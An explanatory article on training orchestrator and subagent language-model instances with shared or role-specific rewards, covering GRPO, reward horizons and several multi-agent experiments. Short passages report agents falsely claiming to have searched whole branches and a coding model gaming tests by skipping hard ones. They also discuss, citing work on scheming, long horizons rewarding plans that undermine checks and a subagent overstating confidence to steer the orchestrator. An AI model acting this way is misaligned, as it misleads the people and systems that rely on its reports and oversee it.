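# Shared and role-specific rewards for orchestrator and subagent instances in language model training

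## Orchestrators, subagents and how reinforcement learning trains them

A language model works as an agent when it can call tools, such as web search or a code interpreter, read the results and continue until it has finished a task. In an orchestrator-subagent system, several instances of a language model divide one task. The orchestrator receives the whole task, creates and instructs the subagents, and produces the final answer. Each subagent has its own context (the text it can read as it works), carries out one assigned subtask, returns a report and ends.

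Developers can get this behaviour from prompts alone. Some now also train it with reinforcement learning, which runs the system on practice tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A single agent's score clearly applies to that agent, but with an orchestrator and a dozen subagents, the developer has to decide which instances to train and what to reward each of them for. Those decisions affect which later consequences each instance learns to take into account.

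### One task from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a commercial example, the Research feature of the company's Claude models. In one test, the system had to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, first makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then breaks the question into subtasks, perhaps one group of companies each, and writes instructions for the subagents.

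Anthropic found that the lead agent's instructions to a subagent need to include an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries to the task. Early versions of the lead agent wrote only short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

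The subagents search in parallel, typically three to five at a time, each in a separate context. They cannot coordinate with one another. In the system Anthropic described, the orchestrator waited for all of them to finish and could not steer them while they ran. Each subagent condenses its findings into a report, and only the report enters the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator reads the reports, creates more subagents if it finds gaps, and otherwise writes the answer.

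Researchers describe the same arrangement more formally. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator can act in the environment directly, delegate a subtask through a tool call, or finish. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a delegation by the role, underlying model, tools and local context that the orchestrator gives to the new subagent. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) adds a budget and a "submit" tool that returns the subagent's result and shuts the subagent down. Combining the subagents' results seems to be the hardest part for current models. When Gao and colleagues had a language model grade orchestrators on splitting tasks, delegating them and combining the results, the scores for combining results were consistently the lowest.

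### Why developers split the work

The main technical reason for using subagents is limited context. A model can read only so much text at once, and its answers can get worse well before it reaches that limit. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens, nearly all of them irrelevant to the fault. A subagent can read the history and pass back the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. *SwarmResearch* (2026), a system of coding agents, separates contexts in the same way. Its workers see their own files and, in some cases, the history of the attempt they are building on, while the orchestrator sees summaries of every attempt. Fresh contexts also leave its workers less anchored to approaches that others have already tried.

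Speed is the other common reason, though the evidence for it is more mixed. Anthropic reported that running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, compared with early agents that searched one step at a time. It later cautioned that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent because they do so much more computation. It described thoroughness as the primary benefit of working in parallel.

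That thoroughness takes more tokens. In Anthropic's data, multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On an internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents (both 2025 models) outperformed Claude Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Part of that gain probably came from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

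### How a score changes the model

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly relies on policy gradients. The "policy" is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. Training begins with a rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task, including every instance's text and tool calls. A grader or an automatic check then scores the attempt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the update that follows to a product of two factors:

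change in weights ∝ (how good the outcome was) × (the direction that makes the action more likely)

A positive first factor makes the actions in the rollout more probable, and a negative one less probable. The method does not require an explanation of why an attempt worked. Over many rollouts, actions that tend to precede good scores become more probable and the rest become less so.

Raw scores work poorly as weights on updates. If every attempt at an easy task scores between 0.8 and 1, training reinforces the weak attempts almost as much as the strong ones. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, which is roughly the expected score on that task. The difference, called the advantage, is how much better a rollout or action scored than the baseline. Its sign sets the direction of the update and its magnitude sets the strength. A baseline that does not depend on the action makes individual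 updates less noisy without changing the average update.

Older methods train a second network, often as large as the first, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question. Group-relative methods have since become the default for language models, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026). For each rollout in the group,

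advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation)

If four rollouts of one task score 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means a correct final answer, the mean is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the text of the two successful rollouts more likely and the text of the two failed rollouts less likely, with equal weight on each rollout.

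The exact values depend on the normalization convention, a point that *OR Else* (2026) raises about GRPO in general. The figures above use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts. The sample standard deviation divides by one fewer and would give ±0.87. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which would give ±0.5.

A rollout's advantage depends as much on the other rollouts' scores as on its own reward. If the scores were 1, 1, 1 and 0, each success would earn an advantage of only about +0.58 and the single failure would get −1.73. If all four rollouts succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. GRPO trains the model on differences between attempts at the same task, so it neither reinforces nor discourages behaviour that all the attempts share.

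In its basic form, GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a successful attempt reinforces any wrong turns it contained. This is tolerable for a short answer to a mathematics problem but a serious weakness for agents. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that agent rollouts routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, with one score at the end. If the rollout fails, dozens of sound actions can receive the same penalty as the one bad tool call that preceded them. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each instance or decision contributed to a reward. Subagents make it harder because the mistake may lie in an instruction, a search, a report or the orchestrator's reading of that report.

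*s³* (2026), which trains teams of agents that share a message board, applies the update only to tokens that an agent generated itself. Messages from teammates serve only as context. Under the same rule in an orchestrator-subagent system, a subagent would learn from the wording of its report, while the orchestrator would learn only from what it wrote before and after reading that report.

### Three design choices

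A developer training such a system has to choose which instances to update, what reward to give each, and whether they share weights.

The simplest approach is to train only the orchestrator and keep the subagents frozen, which means they run during training but their weights stay fixed. Moonshot AI did this for *Kimi K2.5* (2026), whose swarm of agents completed wide searches up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. A frozen subagent is part of the orchestrator's environment, much like a search engine. The alternative is co-training, which updates the orchestrator and the subagents in the same run.

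Under a shared outcome reward, every trained instance that took part in a task receives the same score for the finished task. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), for example, all agents train on one collective advantage, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. A developer can instead compute role-specific rewards, separately for the orchestrator and for the subagents. The narrowest of these is the subtask reward, which scores a subagent only on the subtask it was assigned. Many methods combine several signals. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, sorted a hand-picked pool of 84 works by reward type and counted 15 hybrids, 10 shared rewards, 4 individual rewards and 3 role-based ones. Most of the other works either defined no reward of this kind or used rewards specific to orchestration, debate or checking. The pool is not a representative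 sample, but it shows that the field has not converged on one type of reward.

One set of weights can serve every role, with the prompt specifying whether the model is the orchestrator or a subagent, or each role can have its own weights. *TeamGym* (2026), a training environment for teams whose members hold different pieces of information, demonstrates both approaches. In one setting, a coordinator policy and a participant policy learn to work together. In the other, which has no coordinator, all participants share a single policy.

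These choices can mostly be made independently. For example, *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (2026) starts from a formulation in which each role has its own parameters but a single outcome reward trains them all. Some choices make others irrelevant, however. If a subagent is frozen, it needs no reward.

### Horizon and myopic training

The choice of reward also settles how far into the future an action's consequences can still affect its reward. That distance is the horizon. In the standard theory, an agent learns to maximise a sum of present and future rewards,

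r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more distant rewards count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define myopic optimisation as the extreme case of γ = 0, where only the reward for the immediate action remains and the effective horizon is one step.

Language model training usually sets the discount factor γ to 1, so discounting does little to limit the horizon. The horizon depends instead on when the grader measures the outcome. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the relevant span as extending as far as the consequences that actually influence the training updates. For a subagent, the natural boundary is the end of its own subtask, so myopic training here means rewarding its actions only for consequences up to that point, even if the subtask takes dozens of steps.

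Safety researchers care how far ahead training makes a system plan because a long horizon can reward plans whose early steps bring benefits only later, including plans that undermine the checks on the system. A human overseer may not recognise such a plan from its separate steps. A short horizon removes the reward for these plans, but also for good long plans that the overseer would not have thought of.

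Myopic training does not guarantee a short-sighted model. Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded during training for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. The model could still learn to pursue gold coins over all time, because a model with that goal might score just as well within the ten minutes.

### Two ways to report

To illustrate the reward choices, suppose that the orchestrator handling the earlier question about board members has asked one subagent to list the chip makers' directors. The subagent can return a terse report with only the names, or a thorough one that also notes that one company's website looked out of date and that two sources disagreed about a recent resignation.

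Suppose also that each report has two scores. The subtask score comes from a grader that sees only the subagent's assignment and report. Final success is the probability that the orchestrator produces a correct final answer when it works from that report. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Subagent's report | Subtask score | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Thorough, with caveats | 0.8 | 0.7 |

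## Giving every instance the same final reward

With these numbers, a shared outcome reward favours the thorough report, which earns 0.7 on average compared with 0.5 for the terse one, regardless of which report the subtask grader scores higher.

*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this method on language models. Each team consists of several copies of a small model that work at the same time and can message one another, with no orchestrator or assigned roles. The experiments are still informative about rewards because they compare teams trained under a shared reward with otherwise identical teams trained under individual rewards.

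### From one team score to an update

Training on a problem starts with eight independent team attempts. In each attempt, four agents run on the same weights but keep separate contexts, and none sees its teammates' reasoning or tool results. An agent can send text to one teammate or broadcast it to all. When a message arrives, the recipient gets a notification and has to call a second tool to read it.

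Each team then receives one score:

team reward = success × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

Success is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half its token allowance earns 0.875, and one that uses all of it earns 0.75, so even the most wasteful success scores higher than any failure. Failed teams are not penalized for the tokens they use, since a penalty would reward a losing team for giving up early. The score uses the team's best result because, Jha and colleagues argue, an average across members would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then debate towards a consensus.

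GRPO then compares whole teams instead of single agents, using the mean and standard deviation of the eight team rewards.

Suppose two of the eight teams succeed, one using a quarter of its tokens and the other using half. Their rewards are 0.9375 and 0.875, and the other six teams get 0. The mean is about 0.23 and the standard deviation about 0.39, so the two successful teams get advantages of +1.81 and +1.65, and each failed team gets −0.58. Every token that any member of the first team generated, whether in a message, a tool call or private reasoning, gets an advantage of +1.81.

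If all eight teams succeed, their rewards differ only because of token use, so training on that group purely encourages using fewer tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If four teams get a reward of 0.95 and four get 0.90, their advantages are +1 and −1.

The update covers only the text that agents wrote, not the messages they received. It averages over the tokens within each team before averaging over teams, so that teams that write more do not get more weight.

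The method never estimates what each agent contributed and relies entirely on comparing teams. An agent that did nothing useful in a successful team gets the same positive advantage as its teammates. The signal for each agent also becomes noisier as the team grows, because its actions account for a smaller share of the outcome. Even so, *Avalon-M1* reports that plain training on the team reward matched finer credit methods on benchmarks based on the video game StarCraft, though researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have mostly treated a team reward as too weak on its own and added such methods.

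### Pooling private numbers

In the first task, each of four agents receives one whole number from 1 to 99, and the team has to return all four in ascending order, so no agent can succeed alone. Jha and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, an open model from Alibaba with 0.6 billion parameters, for 200 updates on 32 problems each. The prompt explained the task and gave an example of a broadcast, but the model saw no demonstrations. Before training, its teams solved 1.6% of the test problems.

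Training on the shared reward raised that to 93%. Two comparison runs started from the same model and collected the same number of attempts. The first trained the model to reproduce everything its successful teams had written, including redundant messages, and left out the failures. It reached 35%. The second kept messaging in place but rewarded each agent only when its own list was correct. It reached 13%.

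These figures are averages over six evaluation seeds on 32 problems that the model had not trained on. The seeds capture random variation in the model's answers but not in training, because each condition had only one training run. Training from such a low starting point can fail by chance, so the test scores alone leave some doubt about the comparison. The training logs are more persuasive because they record how the agents' behaviour changed.

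Early in the shared-reward run, about half the teams included an agent that never sent its number, and most of the others exchanged direct messages. The few teams in which every agent broadcast exactly once had a success rate about 30 percentage points higher than teams that exchanged direct messages on the same problem. Over the first 100 updates, teams with a silent member did about 13 points worse than those that exchanged direct messages. These gaps directly affected the advantages. Teams moved first to repeated broadcasts and then, in about 80% of cases, to one broadcast per agent.

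The agents also deliberated less before they shared their numbers. Their median opening thought shrank from at least 700 words to 65, and by the end almost every agent sent its number before reading anything. In 71% of the teams that failed during the second half of training, an agent had all four numbers but copied one of them incorrectly.

This behaviour carried over to teams of eight and twelve without further training. Teams of eight beat both comparison runs by more than 50 points and teams of twelve beat them by 18, but every method did poorly with sixteen agents. This is partly because each agent needs more transfers to succeed as the team grows. If each transfer of a number succeeds with probability q, a given agent in a team of N collects all the others' numbers with probability q^(N−1). At q = 0.95, that is 86% in a team of four and only 46% in a team of sixteen.

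### Why individual rewards led to silence

Under individual rewards, an agent gains nothing by sending its own number, because the number helps only its teammates. Jha and colleagues describe this as a social dilemma. Every agent would be more likely to complete the list if they all shared, but each is better off waiting for the others to share first.

When three agents on a team broadcast their numbers and the fourth stays silent, only the fourth can complete the list. In the individual-reward run, GRPO compared all 32 agents that attempted a problem (eight teams of four). If the silent agent were the only one of the 32 to answer correctly, its advantage would be +5.57. Each of the others would get −0.18, including the three teammates whose messages made the answer possible. The update would make agents more likely to stay silent instead of sharing their numbers.

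Under a shared reward, if that team were the only one of the eight to succeed, all four members would get +2.65. That update would also reinforce the fourth agent's silence. Over many attempts, however, teams with a silent member succeed less often, so the shared reward discourages silence on average.

The logs of the individual-reward run fit this account. Between updates 151 and 200, agents that never sent a message were correct more often than agents that did (5.6% vs. 1.8%), but their teams succeeded about six percentage points less often. The share of agents that read their messages before first sending one rose to 48%. Over the last 100 updates, about three quarters of failed teams contained an agent that never sent anything. The agents moved away from sharing during the run, whereas a reward too sparse to learn from would have left their habits roughly unchanged.

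The silent agents' written reasoning shows little sign of a deliberate strategy. Late in training, they planned to send their number in 47% of their turns and mentioned reward or credit in only 1%. Interruptions seem to account for much of the silence. Agents that received a notification during their first turn read the message and then spent their later turns mainly on their inbox. In a sample from update 195, 54% of interrupted agents never sent a message, compared with 16% of the others. Individual rewards did not discourage this habit. Under the shared reward, agents learned to send their number before any notification could arrive.

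In this experiment, "individual reward" meant rewarding each agent for solving the whole problem itself, so the 13% figure is not evidence against subtask rewards. A developer could instead reward each agent for reporting its own number correctly, and a silent agent would then earn nothing.

### A shorter run by Hugging Face

Number pooling is also the first example in Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial series from a company that hosts open models. The run used the same model, team size and reward as Jha and colleagues' run, but 75 updates instead of 200. According to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, the success rate in training rose from 6.6% over the first five updates to 82.3% over the last five, and the trained team solved 26 of 32 held-out problems.

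Token use per attempt fell by 37%, from about 12,800 to 8,000, even though the number of messages rose from 3.5 to 6.3. Early in training, eight attempts at a problem used about 103,000 tokens and produced at least one success 37.5% of the time. By the end, a single attempt succeeded far more often and used about a thirteenth as many tokens.

The four agents sent an average of six messages, which suggests that training stopped during the phase of repeated broadcasts. Only 18% of teams had settled on one broadcast per agent. An even shorter run of 50 updates took under five hours on two H100 graphics processors and reached 60.9% on held-out problems.

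These runs make it unlikely that the original shared-reward result was a fluke of one training run. They do not test the social dilemma, since Hugging Face trained its teams only on the shared reward. In later posts, Hugging Face plans to compare a team with a single agent on an equal budget, using tasks that one agent can solve.

### Searching a tree

A single agent can solve Jha and colleagues' second task, in which four agents look for the exit from a tree-shaped maze of 391 rooms. Each junction has three doors leading deeper, and the exit is at one of 27 dead ends. A complete search can take 780 moves, usually more than one agent can make within its token allowance. Each agent explores its own copy of the maze, and the attempt ends as soon as one of them finds the exit.

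This time the model was Qwen3-1.7B, and before reinforcement learning it learned to imitate scripted explorers in smaller mazes. These explorers announced which branch they were about to take and reported branches they had exhausted, so the agents already knew how to share findings when reinforcement learning began. The solo agents in the comparison learned from matching scripts without messages, and trained with the same number of individual attempts and the same token allowance per agent.

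| Condition | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Shared reward, no messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Four solo agents, counting any success | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Shared reward, no demonstrations | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Four solo agents, no demonstrations | 12.0% | 15.1% |

Individual reward did about as well as shared reward here, and the one-point difference is well within the noise. Jha and colleagues think this is because there is no conflict, since any agent can reach the exit and teammates' reports help it earn its own reward.

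That explains why agents benefit from reading messages better than it explains why they kept sending them. Only the agent that reached the exit earned the individual reward, so a useful report could help a teammate get there first. The agents probably kept sending messages because of the demonstrations. They started out messaging as the scripts did, and reinforcement learning hardly changed this. Jha and colleagues did not test individual rewards without demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether such agents would have started sharing on their own. Without demonstrations, a team trained on the shared reward did no better than four solo agents.

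The 19-point gain from messages in the table probably overstates their value. Agents trained as a team without messages favoured the first door listed at a junction, so they often searched the same branch. Solo agents, by chance, spread almost evenly over the three doors at the first junction. With four agents, the messaging team led the solo agents by 9.4 points, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the lead was 7.3 points and remained significant. With eight or more, it disappeared because the solo agents found the exit almost every time. In this task, communication mainly helped teams reach a high success rate with fewer agents.

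Agents sometimes falsely reported a branch as exhausted after seeing at most half of it. The exit was in that branch 13% of the time. In 65% of these false reports, the agent claimed to have checked every door. Teams in which an agent had read a false report about the branch containing the exit succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams.

A shared reward should discourage such reports, because they make the team less likely to succeed. Yet between the first 50 updates and the last 50, the share of teams in which an agent read a false report fell only from 12% to 10%, a change within the noise. The affected teams still found the exit more than half the time, and when they did, the reward also reinforced the false report. The equivalent for the subagent checking company directors would be to report that it had verified a list after looking at half of it. If the orchestrator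 often gets the right answer anyway, a shared reward may take a long time to remove the false claim.

### What changes with an orchestrator

In both tasks, any agent could provide the solution. In an orchestrator-subagent system, only the orchestrator writes the final answer, so every subagent resembles an agent holding a number that someone else needs. A subagent could never earn an individual reward for giving the right final answer, so the developer has to give it a share in the team's reward or grade its subtask separately.

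Different roles can also unbalance the update, because the averaging that Jha and colleagues use gives equal weight to every token within a team. In a hypothetical team where an orchestrator writes 5,000 tokens and ten subagents write 20,000 each, the orchestrator's text would carry about 2% of the team's weight in the update, even if the way it divided the task decided the outcome. Teams of four copies with the same job avoid most of this problem.

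Jha and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on two tasks with small models are a narrow basis for conclusions about larger systems. There is little other evidence on the plain method because few developers of language model teams train every agent on an unmodified shared reward. According to *Avalon-M1*, most either train only the planner and freeze the other agents or try to estimate each agent's contribution.

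## How far ahead a short-lived subagent learns to look

A subagent writes its report and ends, often long before the orchestrator produces the final answer. Under a shared outcome reward, the subagent's training update depends on that answer, so training rewards its text for effects that appear only after it has ended.

### The update for a subagent that has ended

Suppose a task takes T steps and one subagent works from step j to step k, where k comes before T. At each step t, the subagent reads its context so far, hₜ, and produces some text, aₜ. The model gives that text a probability π(aₜ | hₜ), and ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability. At step T, the grader gives the final answer a score R, which is compared with a baseline b.

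Under a shared outcome reward, the subagent's part of the average update is

average of (R − b) × [sum from t = j to k of ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)]

The sum stops at step k because the subagent wrote nothing after that. R depends on everything up to step T, so the update to the subagent's text also reflects what happened after step k.

For a given report m, let Q(m) be the final score R averaged over all the ways the orchestrator and later subagents might continue. Replacing R with Q(m) leaves the average update unchanged, so training pushes the subagent towards reports with a high Q. The subagent does not have to predict what happens after its report, because training does the averaging by running and grading many rollouts.

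Under a subtask reward, a grader gives the assignment and the report a score g as soon as the subagent ends. The update becomes

average of (g − b′) × [sum from t = j to k of ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)]

where b′ is the average subtask score. Nothing after step k enters this expression. A good grader may anticipate what the orchestrator will need, but the subagent then learns from the grader's forecast and not from what actually happened.

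If the subagent's weights are frozen, its part of the update is zero. The orchestrator still learns from R, and it may learn to write instructions that get better reports from the unchanged subagent.

With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of the usual 1, a reward 200 steps away would count for about 13% of its value. This would make the update smaller, but if two reports led to tasks of the same length, it would not change which one the update favours. The behaviour of later instances matters more. If the orchestrator ignores caveats, reports with and without them have the same Q, so the shared reward does not favour either.

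Carlsmith warns in *Scheming AIs* that the "intuitive episode", the stretch of activity that seems like a natural unit, may differ from the span that training rewards. For example, training a transformer (the standard language model architecture) favours early computation that helps with later tokens, so someone who treats the prediction of one token as an episode would wrongly conclude that language models are never under pressure to think further ahead. Under a shared reward, the span that counts for a subagent likewise extends past its own context to step T, even though that context seems like a natural unit. The link between the subagent's work and the later result is less direct than in Carlsmith's example, because the orchestrator reads the report as plain text in a separate context and only the score connects the final answer to the subagent's update.

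### The two reports under each reward

In the example about chip makers' directors, suppose that the subagent is equally likely to write the terse report and the thorough one. The baseline is then 0.6 for final success and 0.85 for the subtask score, which gives these average advantages:

| Training | Thorough report | Terse report |
|---|---|---|
| Shared outcome reward | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Subtask reward | −0.05 | +0.05 |
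| Frozen subagent | no update | no update |

If one parameter sets the log-odds of writing the thorough report, and p is the probability of writing it, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two reports' scores. At p = 0.5, the gradient is 0.25 × 0.2 = +0.05 under the shared reward and 0.25 × (−0.1) = −0.025 under the subtask reward.

Individual rollouts are much noisier than these averages. The final answer is either right or wrong, so a thorough report gets an advantage of +0.4 in 70% of rollouts and −0.6 in the other 30%, where training discourages a report it should encourage. The 0.2 gap in success would reach twice its standard error only after about 46 rollouts with each report. If a subtask grader always gave the same report the same score, one rollout of each would be enough to show which it scored higher.

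The two rewards conflict here only because the subtask grader ranks the reports in the opposite order from the final outcome. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) makes the general point that when intermediate rewards reverse the outcome's ranking, the behaviour that maximises them is no longer best for the outcome, and when they tie, it may not be. If the grader in the example gave the thorough report 0.95, both rewards would train the same habit, and an observer could not tell from the reports whether the subagent was trained on the subtask grade or the final outcome.

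### Signal, behaviour and goal

The derivation establishes that the training signal covers the whole task. It does not establish that the subagent's behaviour becomes more useful to the whole task, or the much stronger claim that the subagent represents the final outcome and writes its report to bring that outcome about.

A training signal that covers the whole task may still fail to produce useful behaviour. The signal may be too noisy, or the orchestrator may make poor use of good reports. The subagent may also never try writing the better report, in which case reinforcement learning cannot strengthen that behaviour.

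Useful behaviour also doesn't show that a subagent is pursuing a goal. One subagent might have learned always to mention conflicting sources, while another works out what the orchestrator needs for a correct final answer and concludes that it should mention them. If both write the thorough report and succeed 70% of the time, training on their rewards doesn't favour either one.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make the same point about reward in general in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*: a model can consistently take high-reward actions without any internal concept of reward. A narrow habit is enough to make a coding model game its tests by marking every difficult one to be skipped, an example from their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

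Training could still produce the stronger result, because the update covers a subagent's written reasoning as well as its report. If reasoning about the final answer tends to lead to better reports, training will make it more common. But a habit that yields the same reports with less reasoning would earn the same reward, or a higher one if token use is penalized.

The difference would show in situations that training did not cover. If the orchestrator already had reliable information about resignations and extra caveats would only confuse it, a subagent with a fixed habit would include the caveats anyway, while one that pursued the final outcome would leave them out. The second subagent might also omit a true finding that it expected the orchestrator to misread, or overstate its confidence so that the orchestrator kept a correct answer. A habit of thorough reporting would not produce these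 attempts to steer the orchestrator.

### What affects the horizon in practice

Noise is the main obstacle to learning from a distant reward. Zhang's survey of orchestration traces argues informally that when all decisions share one final reward, each decision's signal becomes harder to distinguish as the trace grows. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang adds that no universal formula links task length to the noise in the updates, and that this noise also depends on the baseline and on how the rollouts vary.

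A subagent can train better on a reward closer to its own work. On a text-based crafting benchmark, *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) compared passing the top-level agent's reward down to every subagent with rewarding each subagent for its own task. The second method gave faster training and better results.

Having many subagents in a rollout adds to the noise. Suppose ten subagents with shared weights each choose between a terse and a thorough report, and each choice changes the chance of final success by 0.02 instead of 0.2. Each rollout now contains ten reports to learn from, but each report has a tenth of the effect, so training needs about ten times as many rollouts, or roughly 920 instead of 92, to detect the benefit of thorough reports with the same confidence. That is feasible in a large run, since Jha and colleagues' number-pooling run included 51,200 team attempts. But in a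 real run the model has to learn many habits at once, and rare situations may never occur often enough to learn from.

A subagent also cannot adapt to a wider task that it cannot see. Suppose that half of all questions turn on recent resignations and the other half do not, with these invented chances of final success:

| Question | Thorough report | Terse report |
|---|---|---|
| Turns on recent resignations | 0.9 | 0.4 |
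| Does not | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A subagent that sees only "list the chip makers' directors" has to write the same kind of report for both overall questions. Its best policy is to always write a thorough report, which succeeds 70% of the time. A subagent that also sees the overall question can choose the better report each time and succeed 75% of the time. A shared reward can train the first subagent only in a reporting habit that works well on average, while it rewards the second for taking the wider task into account.

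Real systems differ in how much information they give subagents. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web research system in which each subagent receives a bounded objective, relevant evidence and unresolved constraints, but not the orchestrator's full history. Jha and colleagues' *s³*, by contrast, gives every agent a prompt that describes the team's shared objective. Such a prompt makes it easier to learn behaviour that serves the whole task, because the subagent does not have to infer the objective from rewards. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because a subagent that serves the final outcome may be following its instructions, and might have done the same without any shared reward.

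### Experiments on trained subagents

No published experiment appears to measure directly how far ahead a trained subagent looks. A direct test would be to train one copy of a subagent under a shared reward and another under a subtask reward, then give both copies choices on which the two rewards conflict.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) used this kind of conflict in an earlier test of learning systems. Its main environment resembled a prisoner's dilemma played over time, in which defecting is best for a myopic agent and cooperating is best for one that counts later rewards. Other environments, where the two incentives agreed or were unrelated, served as baselines to distinguish a systematic preference for later rewards from random choices or failed training.

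Wu and colleagues provide the closest evidence from an orchestrator-subagent system. In one of their runs, the orchestrator and subagents shared weights and all received the team's advantage, which depended only on the final answer. A separate language model judged whether each subagent's report was helpful, neutral or harmful to the research. On BrowseComp, the share of helpful reports fell from 27.1% before reinforcement learning to 21.2% after it, while harmful ones rose from 12.9% to 13.8%. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 71.0%.

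A signal that covered the whole task therefore did not make the reports more useful, at least by this measure. The judge assessed each report's potential value, not whether the orchestrator used it. The result may also partly reflect problems with the training set-up, since accuracy fell to 70.4% in a comparison run that trained the orchestrator with the subagents frozen.

Results look better when the model that reads the subagent's output stays fixed. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) reviews search and memory subagents whose reward depends on what a frozen model later does with their output. One of them, a search agent called s3 (unrelated to Jha and colleagues' method of the same name), was rewarded for the value its searches added. After training on general questions, it reached 76.6% on specialised medical questions, compared with 71.8% for Search-R1, an agent trained end to end. A frozen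 reader keeps Q stable, whereas in co-training the best report can change as the orchestrator learns. The comparison shows that a subagent can learn useful behaviour from a reward that depends on another model's later work, but it does not isolate the effect of freezing the reader.

### A chain of short-lived instances

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies instances that follow one another instead of working for an orchestrator. Its simulator, SMB Bench, puts a model in charge of buying produce for a wholesaler over 90 days. A fresh instance starts each morning with the business records and a notebook from earlier days. The grader scores the whole period once, at the end, by the change in the business's value. Some consequences take weeks to appear. For example, customers who receive incomplete deliveries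 gradually order less.

The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, from saved mornings between days 60 and 85. They ran four continuations from each morning and rewarded those that ended with more profit than the original run. All the text in a continuation, which covered the remaining 5 to 30 mornings, received the same advantage, so an instance's update depended on what its successors did. Eight of the 16 groups produced no training signal because all four continuations succeeded or all four failed.

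After four updates, the trained model behaved more consistently on a business it had not seen. It could buy emergency stock to protect customers from short deliveries, and it withdrew this protection 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one in twelve. Yet the model recognised the effects of empty shelves in its reasoning about as often as before (85.6%, up from 84.7%). Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance.

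The model's behaviour with delayed benefits thus improved, but its understanding of one important delayed effect did not measurably improve. This would be expected if training had strengthened a habit. However, the prompt for both models included a rule to protect every customer from the first day, and training may only have made the model follow that rule more reliably.

Bansal and colleagues had earlier tried the opposite reward, a score for restocking individual items. When they optimised it, the daily score rose but profit over the 90 days fell. Decisions on different mornings affected one another through delivery fees, ageing stock and shared cash, which a score for one item could not capture.

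### Whether models look ahead or pursue the reward

A subagent that pursued the final outcome would need to look ahead. There is evidence that neural networks can learn to do this when a task requires it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly a model's computation before its output was related to its later choices. The relationship faded quickly in models trained on an artificial grammar but persisted in models trained to find paths. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found representations inside a chess network of good moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns.

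Language models do not always use the look-ahead they write down. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models playing the board game four-in-a-row. The models looked an average of 1.78 turns ahead, compared with estimates of four to six for human players. A formula using only the position immediately after each candidate move predicted the models' choices better than one using the whole search.

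Chen and colleagues then edited the reasoning of three models. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the text about the move's immediate consequences reduced that to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis made little further difference. The study covers only one game, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested. It also concerns how models plan, and a subagent could learn to write reports with useful later effects without planning.

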